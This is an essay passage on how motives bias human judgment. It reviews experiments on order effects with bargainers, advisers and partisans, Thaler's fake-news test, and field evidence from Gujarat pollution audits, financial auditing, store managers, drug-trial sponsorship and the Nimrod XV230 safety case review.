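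Friesen, Campbell and Kay also tested the reverse effect. When they presented a question as one that evidence couldn't settle, religious people held their beliefs with more conviction, and political partisans judged their opponents more harshly. Motives can therefore lead people to treat a question as untestable, and can also have more influence on their beliefs when it is. A person under threat can decide that evidence can't test a belief, and may then hold it more firmly than before.

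Suppose money goes missing while the nephew is at the till. This contradicts the shopkeeper's letter, which said that he would never steal. She might now say that he has a good heart, which no evidence from a till could disprove, and sincerely feel that she had meant this all along. Someone who saw only the second statement would take it for an ordinary vague compliment. The employer has her first letter, so he can see that her claim became untestable only after evidence had contradicted the original version.

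## Experiments that vary the motive or when it is learned

Drobner's method works only when someone knows the truth and can reveal it. When no one does, an experimenter can randomly assign people a stake in the answer. Another option is to give everyone the same kind of stake and the same evidence, but vary whether they learn about the stake or the evidence first.

### Why order makes no difference to an honest person

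Under Bayes' rule, the order in which an honest person learns a set of facts does not affect the belief he ends with. This is true even when one fact changes the meaning of another. Suppose the employer thinks 80 percent of applicants are honest and receives a glowing letter about the nephew. If he thinks the writer is a careful stranger, he raises his estimate that the nephew is honest to 92 percent. If he then learns that she is an aunt who would vouch for her nephew regardless, he should return to 80. An employer who knew this from the start would have stayed at 80.

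If a coin toss decides which side someone is on, their side carries no information about the facts. So if people who learn their side before reading the evidence disagree more than people who learn it afterwards, knowing their side must have affected how they read. They may, for example, have skipped over facts that hurt their side.

If a case file contains eight facts, four that double the odds that a claim is good and four that halve them, someone who starts at even odds and takes in all eight will finish at even odds. A claimant who misses two of the unfavourable facts will finish at 4 to 1 in favour, and an opponent who misses two of the favourable ones will finish at 4 to 1 against. Their odds differ by a factor of 16, although both read the same file and neither misread anything in it.

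### Bargainers who know their side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports a classic experiment, whose design Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of people read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They knew that they had both received the same pages and that a judge had read them and decided on an award. Each person guessed the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and said what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a payment, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

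Some pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before they read the testimony. Others learned this only after they had read it and made their guesses. The pairs who knew their sides from the start were less likely to settle.

Earlier experiments had found that pairs with very different guesses about the award tended not to settle. But that might have been because stubborn people both cling to extreme guesses and refuse to compromise. In this experiment, stubborn people were equally likely to be in either group, so stubbornness can't explain why the order mattered.

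Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case in *Creating Convergence*. Among pairs who knew their sides first and received no help, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the drivers', and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The bonus for accurate guesses gave people a reason not to exaggerate as a bargaining tactic.

The evidence for the order effect is weaker than its fame suggests. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their sides first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, which seems generous. They also found that people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own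 favour explained the whole effect. The theory predicts this, but the finding is less persuasive when the effect might not exist.

### Advisers with a commission

Unlike bargainers, who are supposed to take sides, advisers are supposed to put the client first. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and colleagues found that an incentive influenced advisers more if they learned of it before receiving other information than if they learned of it afterwards.

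Suppose an adviser earns a commission for recommending investment A but thinks B is better. If she is willing to lie for the money, she can recommend A whether she learned of the commission before or after she judged the investments. Lying should therefore be about equally common in either order, so it can't easily explain why the order matters.

Varying when people learn about a commission for recommending A helps distinguish lying from self-deception. Someone who has already decided that B is better before hearing about the commission can recommend A only by going against her own opinion. Someone who hears about the commission first can let it influence her opinion and then recommend A sincerely. So if people recommend A more often when they hear about the commission first, this suggests that some people who wouldn't lie for a commission will let it influence their judgment.

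Researchers can also ask advisers which investment they would choose for themselves, with no commission attached. A liar who thinks B is better should pick B. If an adviser picks A, that suggests she has talked herself into it, although she might also pick it to avoid looking inconsistent.

### Choosing what to see first

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, asked whether people know that order has this effect and whether they use it. More than 9,000 participants acted as advisers in their experiments.

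Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A was an urn with five balls, three worth $2 and two worth nothing, so a random draw from it paid $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be a good urn, with four $2 balls out of five, or a bad urn, with two out of five, so it also paid $1.20 on average. The adviser then saw one ball drawn from B. By Bayes' rule, a $2 ball makes it 67 percent likely that B is the good urn and raises B's average payout to $1.33, while a worthless ball lowers it to $1.00. An honest adviser would therefore recommend B after a $2 ball and A after a worthless one.

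Advisers also earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried a commission. If that product was B and the ball was worthless, they had to choose between earning the commission and acting in the client's interest.

In a first experiment with 299 advisers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia chose whether each adviser saw the ball or the commission first. Advisers who saw the commission first were more likely to recommend the wrong product to earn it. When the ball and the commission pointed to the same product, the order made no difference.

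In the main experiment, advisers could say whether they wanted to see the ball or the commission first. Among people who said they worked in finance or legal services, 55 percent chose the ball, compared with 45 percent of a general online sample. Figures so close to half could mean that people didn't care about the order, so Saccardo and Serra-Garcia charged 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one order or the other. Thirty percent paid when there was a charge to see the ball first, and 41 percent paid when the charge was to see the commission first.

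Some advisers said they wanted to protect themselves. One preferred to learn the commission later "so that I wasn't tempted to make a decision out of greed". Advisers who chose to see the ball before learning the commission also tended to treat clients more honestly in a separate test, so perhaps the two groups were different kinds of people and the order had no effect.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia gave advisers the order they chose only three times in four. When advisers got their choice and faced a conflict of interest, those who had chosen to see the commission first recommended the commissioned product 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had chosen to see the ball first. When advisers got the opposite of their choice, the two groups behaved alike. If the two influences add together, about 10 points of the gap came from the kind of person who makes each choice and about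 10 from the order in which they saw the information.

Among advisers who chose to see the commission first, those who were shown it first gave more self-serving advice than those who weren't. Choosing the conditions for a biased judgment did not prevent the bias, which bears on the old puzzle of how people can plan to deceive themselves and still be deceived. Mere curiosity about their pay does not easily explain the advisers' choice, because only 13 percent asked to see the commission first when Saccardo and Serra-Garcia reduced what advisers could gain from a distorted belief.

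Outsiders can anticipate the effect too. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let a third person choose the order for an adviser, that person was more likely to show the ball first if their own pay depended on the client doing well. Many people seem to know what produces a bias, even though people are poor at finding one in themselves by introspection.

### Arguing for an assigned side

Little and Nunnari tested for order effects in politics, where people readily accuse each other of motivated reasoning. They used real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting for several offices in Colorado. They could therefore truthfully show people endorsements from either party.

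In the first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans each considered six measures. For each measure they saw which party's politicians supported it, and a short argument for or against it, in random order. Support was about 12 points higher when people's own party endorsed the measure than when the other party did. Swapping an argument against the measure for one in favour changed support by only about 5 points. People also rated arguments as better when they agreed with the conclusion.

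Honest reasoning could also produce these results, although they look like blind loyalty and other researchers have often read similar results that way. Someone who honestly thinks that their party has good judgment should give weight to its endorsements and be suspicious of arguments that contradict what they have good reason to believe. If loyalty distorted how people read the arguments, an endorsement should have had more influence when it came before the arguments. It had slightly less, by 0.8 points, and the margin of error ruled out an increase of more than about 1 point.

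The second study, with another 1,500 people, left out the parties. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against each of three measures, gave them four short pieces of information, and had them write their argument, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side before reading the information, and the others afterwards.

Among people who learned their side afterwards, those who argued for a measure ended up about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. The gap was nearly 12 points among people who knew their side beforehand.

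The 7-point gap is remarkable in itself, because these people had read everything before they had any reason to read it selectively. Apparently, writing the argument was enough to shift their views. This may be innocent, since writing an argument can turn up good points the writer hadn't thought of. But an honest writer would remember having looked for points on only one side and would allow for those they would have found on the other.

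To see where the rest of the gap came from, Little and Nunnari asked for people's opinions after each piece of information. Between the first piece and the fourth, people who knew they would argue for a measure became about 2 points more favourable relative to those who knew they would argue against it, which is about half of the extra gap. The rest may arise because people who knew their side early moved towards it twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote. Little and Nunnari hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

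Another limitation is that people cannot be mistaken about how they would vote the way they can be mistaken about a thief. Little and Nunnari also asked participants to estimate how other people would vote, and paid them for accuracy. The effects on those estimates were about half as large, but still statistically significant.

Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians, their staff and journalists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because they spend so much time arguing. The same may be true of lawyers, or of engineers whose job is to write safety cases. They needn't be greedy or loyal to anyone for this to happen. The participants in the second study had no stake in the ballot measures until a computer told them which side to take, and a few minutes' work shifted their opinions.

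People who write cases for a living normally know the required conclusion before they start, and then spend weeks or months defending it. Their sincere confidence at the end is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is true, though their arguments may still be good. We don't know how large the effect would be for them. Experts know more about their subject than people reading about an unfamiliar ballot measure, which should restrain them, but they also have far longer to persuade themselves.

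Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. In earlier work with the motorcycle case, researchers explained it to the bargainers, who then expected their opponents to show it but thought they themselves were immune. In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues instead had half the pairs write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676, compared with $21,783.

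The experiment had only 49 pairs, all business students, so the true effect could be much smaller. Participants also read in the instructions that judges' rulings tend to disappoint both sides, which may have led some to adjust their guesses without thinking about any particular weakness. Still, explaining the bias alone had failed before, so the list probably caused most of the effect.

### Could ordinary memory explain the order effects?

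The order in which people receive information can affect them even when they have no stake in it. They tend to remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle. It can also matter when they learn the context. In a 1972 experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, people read vague sentences about arranging things into groups. They remembered more if they learned beforehand rather than afterwards that the sentences were about doing laundry, a subject they presumably had no strong feelings about.

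Simple forgetting poses little threat to these experiments because it doesn't push the two sides in opposite directions, which is the effect to be explained. If the claimant and the opponent in the earlier illustration each forget two facts from both sides of the file, they are less informed, but both stay at even odds.

The laundry effect is harder to dismiss. Someone who knows she will argue for a measure may find the useful facts easier to take in because she has a purpose for them, even if she doesn't care whether the measure is any good. Little and Nunnari's best reply is that a party endorsement provides context for an argument too, yet seeing it first made no difference in their first study. But people in the second study had more opportunity to be selective, because they read four pieces of information, not just one argument about each measure. An endorsement also doesn't give people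 a use for what they read next.

In their memory tests, knowing one's side in advance improved recall of helpful information, compared with unhelpful information, by less than 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. So the order effect may come more from how much weight people gave each fact than from which facts they could recall later. This fits poorly with an explanation based on memory, and also with Little and Nunnari's own model, in which people fail to take in or remember what they would rather not know.

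The people in the second study are a borderline case between motivated and honest error. They wanted to write a persuasive argument, which is different from wanting the measure to be good. Concentrating on facts that helped their argument was a sensible way to write it, and their mistake may have come later, when they treated a one-sided selection as if it were complete. A reader who relies on their opinion will be misled in the same direction whether the error was motivated or honest.

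Ordinary inattention is a more serious problem for the adviser experiments. In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's design, the two products were equally good until the adviser saw the ball. Suppose an adviser sees the commission first and then pays little attention to the ball, simply because it came second. She will think the products are about equally good and recommend, with a clear conscience, the one that earns her 15 cents. If the ball favoured that product anyway, she would recommend it whether or not she paid attention. So inattention with no motive behind it would produce the same pattern of recommendations the experiment found.

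Some advisers probably were inattentive. Those who asked for the commission first and got it responded less to the ball, even when it was good news for them. The evidence that they responded even less to bad news was weak. But advisers as a whole gave less weight to balls that conflicted with their commission than to balls that agreed with it. Inattention alone doesn't explain this difference, or why 41 percent of people would pay to see the commission first.

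An order effect is therefore good evidence of a motive only when it favours whichever side people are on and a similar change of order has no such effect on people without a stake. Little and Nunnari mention a 2025 experiment by Pace and colleagues that found no similar order effect when people made a decision about their own consumption.

### A message that should teach people nothing

The economist Michael Thaler devised a test for motives that does not rely on order. In *The Fake News Effect*, about 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on nine political topics, such as crime, refugees and gun laws, and one about their own performance in the experiment. For each question they gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

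They then received a message saying that the right answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which source it was, and they had to say how likely it was to be True News.

Suppose someone's number is 40, which means she sees a 50 percent chance that the right answer is above 40 and a 50 percent chance that it is below. True News will report "higher" if the answer is above 40, and Fake News will report "higher" if it is below, so she should think either source equally likely to send that message. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message shouldn't change her trust in the source, and the same is true of "lower". This holds even though Democrats and Republicans begin with different beliefs, because each person's message refers to their own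 number.

People nevertheless thought that a message was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News if it suited their party than if it didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The effect was significant on eight of the nine political topics, and it was larger among stronger partisans. People also put more trust in messages that flattered their own performance. On neutral topics, their trust was between the levels for welcome and unwelcome political news. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got similar results.

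Participants even trusted Fake News more than True News on the topics where they had a motive. Someone who would like to think that crime is high has probably guessed too high already. He doesn't want to believe the true message, which is that the answer is lower, while the false message encourages him to guess even higher, further from the truth.

The method depends on people reporting their true median. If someone gives 40 but thinks the answer is probably higher, she has an honest reason to trust "higher". Thaler checked for this and found that people with lopsided beliefs didn't cause the result.

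Party loyalty mattered here but not in Little and Nunnari's first study. One likely reason is that Thaler chose topics the parties were already fighting over, while Little and Nunnari needed measures that weren't associated with either party. Thaler's messages also gave people no other basis for judgment, and a wish may have less influence when people have a real argument to consider.

Thaler's test can't detect a wish that has already shaped someone's estimate. If the shopkeeper's affection for her nephew has made her think that very few assistants steal, she will sincerely report a low number, and the test will start from that number. It can detect only how the wish affects her reading of the next message. The test also can't be used on a fact that nobody knows, because somebody has to know the right answer for True News to be true. The order tests can be used on such facts, since they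 compare people with each other instead of with the truth.

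## Field records of experts judging where they have a stake

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers judging unfamiliar questions for small sums. Professionals often have more to gain from a convenient answer, but they also have training and a reputation to lose. Records of their work show similar one-sided errors, but the cause is harder to identify because outside the laboratory people can lie, clients can choose whom to ask, and companies can choose which questions to study.

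### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must file an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator, which can strike off auditors who file false readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happened when the factory no longer chose or paid the auditor.

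The researchers randomly picked about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new arrangement. These plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges back-checked some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

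For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limits than the back-checkers did. This gap shrank to about 5 points under the new arrangement. The plants also began to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they were polluting.

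Honest error could explain part of the original gap. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day, and an honest auditor would then have recorded clean air. But plants under the new arrangement also knew when the auditor was coming, so advance notice doesn't explain why the gap shrank.

Many of the false readings look like lies. Hired auditors charged 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. They also reported fewer very low readings of suspended particles than the back-checkers did. Wishful thinking about a real measurement would not make a very clean plant look dirtier, but someone inventing a figure might well choose one just under the limit. Before the study began, the auditors themselves agreed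 with the plants and the regulator that the audits were unreliable.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits when the plant hadn't hired it, so the new arrangement didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

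The experiment can't show which part of the new arrangement made the difference, because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without back-checks, since auditors could have kept the money and carried on as before. This limits what we can learn from Gujarat about unobservable facts, because a regulator can assign and pay reviewers independently on any question, but can back-check them and reward accuracy only if someone can measure the answer.

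### Auditors who come to share the client's view

Financial auditors are under similar pressure, but more of their work is a matter of judgment, such as deciding whether a company has reasonably estimated how many customers will never pay their bills. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most auditors who slant their conclusions towards a client don't realise they are doing it. The paper calls this gradual process moral seduction.

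In the United States, a company's managers hire the auditor and can fire them, and companies are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Auditors often later take jobs with their clients. Accounting firms also sold other services, such as consulting, which brought in 70 percent of the major firms' profits by 1999. An auditor who knows all this before opening the accounts is like the adviser who sees the commission first. Auditors also approve or reject the client's figures instead of producing their own, and people are more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

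Moore and colleagues describe how this could develop over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. Objecting the next year would mean admitting a mistake, so the auditor lets the client go slightly further. In the third year, the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, both are hiding what they did. An investigator at that point would find lies, even if the trouble had begun with a sincere misjudgment.

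In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, held hearings on auditors' independence. Commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption, and industry lobbyists replied that there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues point out that auditors who are unaware of their bias would never write such a memo. Unbiased auditors wouldn't write one either, so the lack of a memo is some evidence against deliberate corruption but can't distinguish motivated error from honest error.

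Much of the support for moral seduction comes from laboratory experiments. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party biased people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests that people believed their biased statements. The field evidence is weaker. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors, but other researchers dispute this, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on hiring and firing is only indirect. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier. They may be right, but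 that doesn't settle whether auditors deceive themselves.

Audits could favour clients even if no auditor were biased. Suppose ten honest auditors estimate what share of a company's bills its customers will pay. Their answers range from 81 to 99 percent and average 90, the correct figure. A company that wants to look healthy will hire the auditor who says 99. Her error is honest, since she would have given the same answer to anyone, but it appears in the accounts because the company wanted a high estimate.

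### Managers who remember better results

Lying and selection are less plausible explanations for the errors of the managers Huffman and colleagues studied. About 230 managers took part, each running a store in a food and drink chain. The firm ranked them every quarter, and they discussed the results with their superiors. Their bonuses depended on rank, and the median bonus was 22 percent of base salary for the quarter.

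The researchers asked the managers which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and paid about $22 for a correct answer. For the 77 managers with long enough records, they compared the answers with statistical predictions based on past results. Of these managers, 48 percent were more optimistic than the prediction and 21 percent were more pessimistic. In the wider group, managers with more than two years' experience were no more accurate than newer ones.

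Many people can rationally expect to do well, depending on what they have seen, as Benoît and Dubra showed with drivers. Here, Huffman and colleagues knew which rankings the managers had seen. The managers could also have had private information, but the researchers found that even the best-fitting kind could not account for the predictions.

The managers also had to recall their rank in results they had received about two months earlier. Fifty-six percent remembered a rank that was too good and 24 percent one that was too bad, and the average error was more than 30 places in the flattering direction. The top managers remembered their ranks quite accurately. Errors in the middle of the table were also mostly flattering, although ordinary forgetting should produce errors in both directions there, since a manager can guess too high or too low.

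The managers had little reason to lie, because their employer never saw their answers and the researchers paid for accurate ones. Overconfidence made no significant difference to who stayed at the firm, which suggests that the overconfidence did not arise from realistic managers leaving. Self-deception is therefore the most likely explanation, though Huffman and colleagues allow that other mistakes may contribute, such as underestimating how much the rankings reveal. A manager who thinks highly of herself might also forget her rank and honestly infer it from that opinion.

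Overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so their overconfidence apparently did them little harm. Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts that errors will be largest when they do little harm, which may be why the managers stayed overconfident even though they learned the truth every quarter.

### Drug trials that favour the sponsor

Companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017, brought together 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

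Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked well, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked well, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference in how well the studies randomised patients, kept track of them, or reported all the outcomes they had measured. Industry studies were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is receiving which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

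Blinding stops a doctor's hopes from affecting how she rates a patient, but a sponsor can influence a study before it starts and after it ends. The review described in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways of doing this, including how the sponsor frames the question, analyses the data and presents the conclusions. The difference may also have an innocent explanation, since companies know a lot about their own drugs and may pay for trials of the ones most likely to work.

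That innocent explanation is less convincing when two companies' drugs compete directly. In UCSF's *Industry funding changes study results research shows* (2012), Andreas Lundh, who led the review, reported that when a sponsored study compared two drugs, the sponsor's drug usually came out ahead. If each company's drug does better in its own trials, at least one set of results is misleading, unless the trials differed in an important way, such as dose or type of patient.

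Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same sets of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, which another company made. Effexor was more effective in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. On average, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Companies also tested better drugs and chose weaker ones for comparison, but this can't explain the 49 percent because the trials being compared tested the same drugs.

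The sponsored trials were similar to the others in length, dosage and the patients they enrolled. Oostrom found that most of the effect came from which trials were published. Suppose, for example, that two drugs are equally good, and each company runs 20 trials comparing them, with its own drug coming out ahead in 10 by chance. If each company publishes all 10 wins but only 4 of the losses, 71 percent of its published trials will favour its own drug, even though every trial was fair and every report was accurate.

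The people who ran those trials may have made no error. A doctor who reads only the published trials and concludes that the drug is better does make one, perhaps with no wish to believe it. The published record can't show whether the company knowingly hid the trials its drug lost or its staff persuaded themselves that a disappointing trial must have been badly run.

A public register of trials helps in either case, because outsiders can see which trials never reported a result. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and the effect of sponsorship was smaller afterwards. Other rules and attitudes were changing too, so registration may not explain the whole decrease. One advantage of registration is that people can enforce it without knowing which drug is better.

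### When nobody can check the answer

When no back-check is possible, we can still compare the conclusions of people who have different stakes but face the same evidence. Oostrom, for example, didn't need to know which drug was better. Duflo and colleagues mention a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. The companies being rated paid one agency, while investors paid the other. Their ratings of the same companies differed, and differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

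If the evidence is the same and supports only one answer, a gap like this shows that somebody is wrong. If one reviewer puts the chance that a company will repay at 90 percent and another puts it at 60 percent, at least one of them is 15 points or more away from the probability the evidence supports.

The gap between the two agencies' ratings doesn't show which agency is biased. The agency paid by investors may have its own bias, for example if its customers complain more about missed defaults than about ratings that were too harsh. The agency paid by the companies may know more about them. Averaging the two ratings isn't safe either, because both agencies could be too optimistic.

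Strobl and Xia found that the gap grew with the money at stake. This makes a motive more likely, since there is no obvious reason for an honest difference in method to grow with the money. It isn't conclusive, because the most valuable clients may also share the most information. Randomly assigning reviewers to different payers would rule out some other explanations, but we still wouldn't know which group was closer to the truth.

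The Gujarat experiment would have had this problem without its back-checks. Auditors hired by the plants reported 83 percent of readings as within the limits, and auditors working under the new arrangement reported about 15 percentage points fewer. Because the researchers had divided the plants at random, these reports alone would have been good evidence that the arrangement affected what auditors wrote. But the plants' owners could have claimed that the new auditors were exaggerating the pollution to look strict, and nobody could have disproved this from the reports.

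## An accident inquiry: the Nimrod aircraft and its safety case

The engineers in Gujarat could expose a false reading within weeks by measuring again, but nobody can measure whether an aircraft will one day catch fire. A wrong answer may therefore go unnoticed until there is a fire. Investigators can then read the old reports and question the people who wrote them, which lets them study how one mistaken belief arose more closely than an experiment would. The British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave did this in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which examined a military aircraft that caught fire roughly 18 months after its owners finished its safety case.

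### The fire and the safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday call, but all 14 people on board died. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that British forces had not lost so many people in one operational incident since the Falklands War, and that enemy fire was not involved.

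The danger had built up in three steps. The manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, added to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on the duct.

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

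Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's summary of what went wrong. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The engineers had listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73 but left it both open and unclassified. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. In November 2004, with four months' work on the safety case left, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have alerted everyone.

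He also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a form-filling exercise. A long record is evidence of safety, but this one was weaker than it looked because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began. If a flaw in that equipment would destroy one aircraft in the fleet every 20 years on average (an invented figure), the fleet would still have a 55 percent chance of going 12 years without such a loss. Someone who initially thought the flaw as likely as not should therefore have been only about 65 percent sure, after those 12 years, that it wasn't there. After 30 years with the equipment and no such loss, they should have been 82 percent sure.

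### Incompetence, complacency and cynicism

Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". He applies these words to the whole process in his summary, so it takes some interpretation to match each of them to particular findings, and then to honest error, motivated error or knowing misconduct.

The evidence of incompetence is mostly in the documents. Haddon-Cave found BAE's reports full of errors of fact, analysis and risk rating. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. Hurried or inexperienced people could make such mistakes even with no stake in the aircraft, so honest error is a reasonable explanation. The hazards were discussed at a meeting in August 2004. George Baber, who led the ministry's team, told the inquest that the team would not have passed the aircraft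 as safe to fly if it had known what it learned later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. This also fits honest error, but someone who had deceived himself at that meeting could sincerely give the same account.

It was different when QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Its staff may have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe, but they must have known that they hadn't checked, and by signing they told other people that somebody had. Similarly, the shopkeeper could honestly trust her nephew but lie by writing that she had gone through a year of takings when she hadn't opened the books. A safety case contains claims about the system and about the work done to check it, and people can be honestly wrong about the first while being dishonest about the second.

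Complacency is the hardest of the three to classify. People at the ministry had reasons to want the aircraft to be safe. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave says the organisation above the Nimrod team had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years. A former senior officer told him that anyone who wanted promotion had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to be on top of the budget. Finding a serious hazard would have meant delay and expense.

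There are also signs of a double standard. In July 1998 a review team warned that shrinking resources were making it harder to keep the ageing Nimrods safe. Notes from a meeting that September dismiss the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". If nobody asked those who thought all was well for substantive evidence, the difference in treatment is what a directional motive would produce. But the meeting was two and a half years before work on the safety case began, so it is better evidence about habits at the ministry than about the people who wrote the case.

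Haddon-Cave says the savings and constant reorganisation distracted Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles, which partly explains their failures but does not excuse them. A manager may fail to look at a hazard because he is busy or because he is afraid of what he will find. These are different errors, but they leave the same gap in the file. After 30 years of flying, even a manager with no worries about money might have expected to find nothing. The ministry had about 100 project teams like Baber's, and if it had given savings targets to half of them at random, we could compare how the two halves rated their hazards. As it is, Haddon-Cave's findings fit honest error, motivated error, or some of each in different people.

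Haddon-Cave's finding of cynicism is the one that best fits knowing misconduct. He found that BAE, at handover meetings in 2004, gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly, and "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards remained open or unclassified. He held three BAE managers mainly responsible for the company's failings. The finding of cynicism has firmer support than the others because the state of the reports can be compared with what BAE told its customer about them.

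Even so, "deliberately" is a judgment about intent. The open hazards were in the reports, so a BAE engineer might have assumed the customer would read them. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings and apologised, but referred to "mistakes" in its safety review. Haddon-Cave said BAE had been "in denial" throughout his inquiry, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

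If he is right about the meetings, the managers hid the fact that work was unfinished. They could still have believed that the Nimrod was safe, and that belief would have made the deception easier, because hiding gaps in the analysis of a safe aircraft seems to hurt nobody. An honest or motivated error can lead to a lie, much as in the account of auditors who drift into fraud over several years.

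### Asking engineers to show that a system is safe

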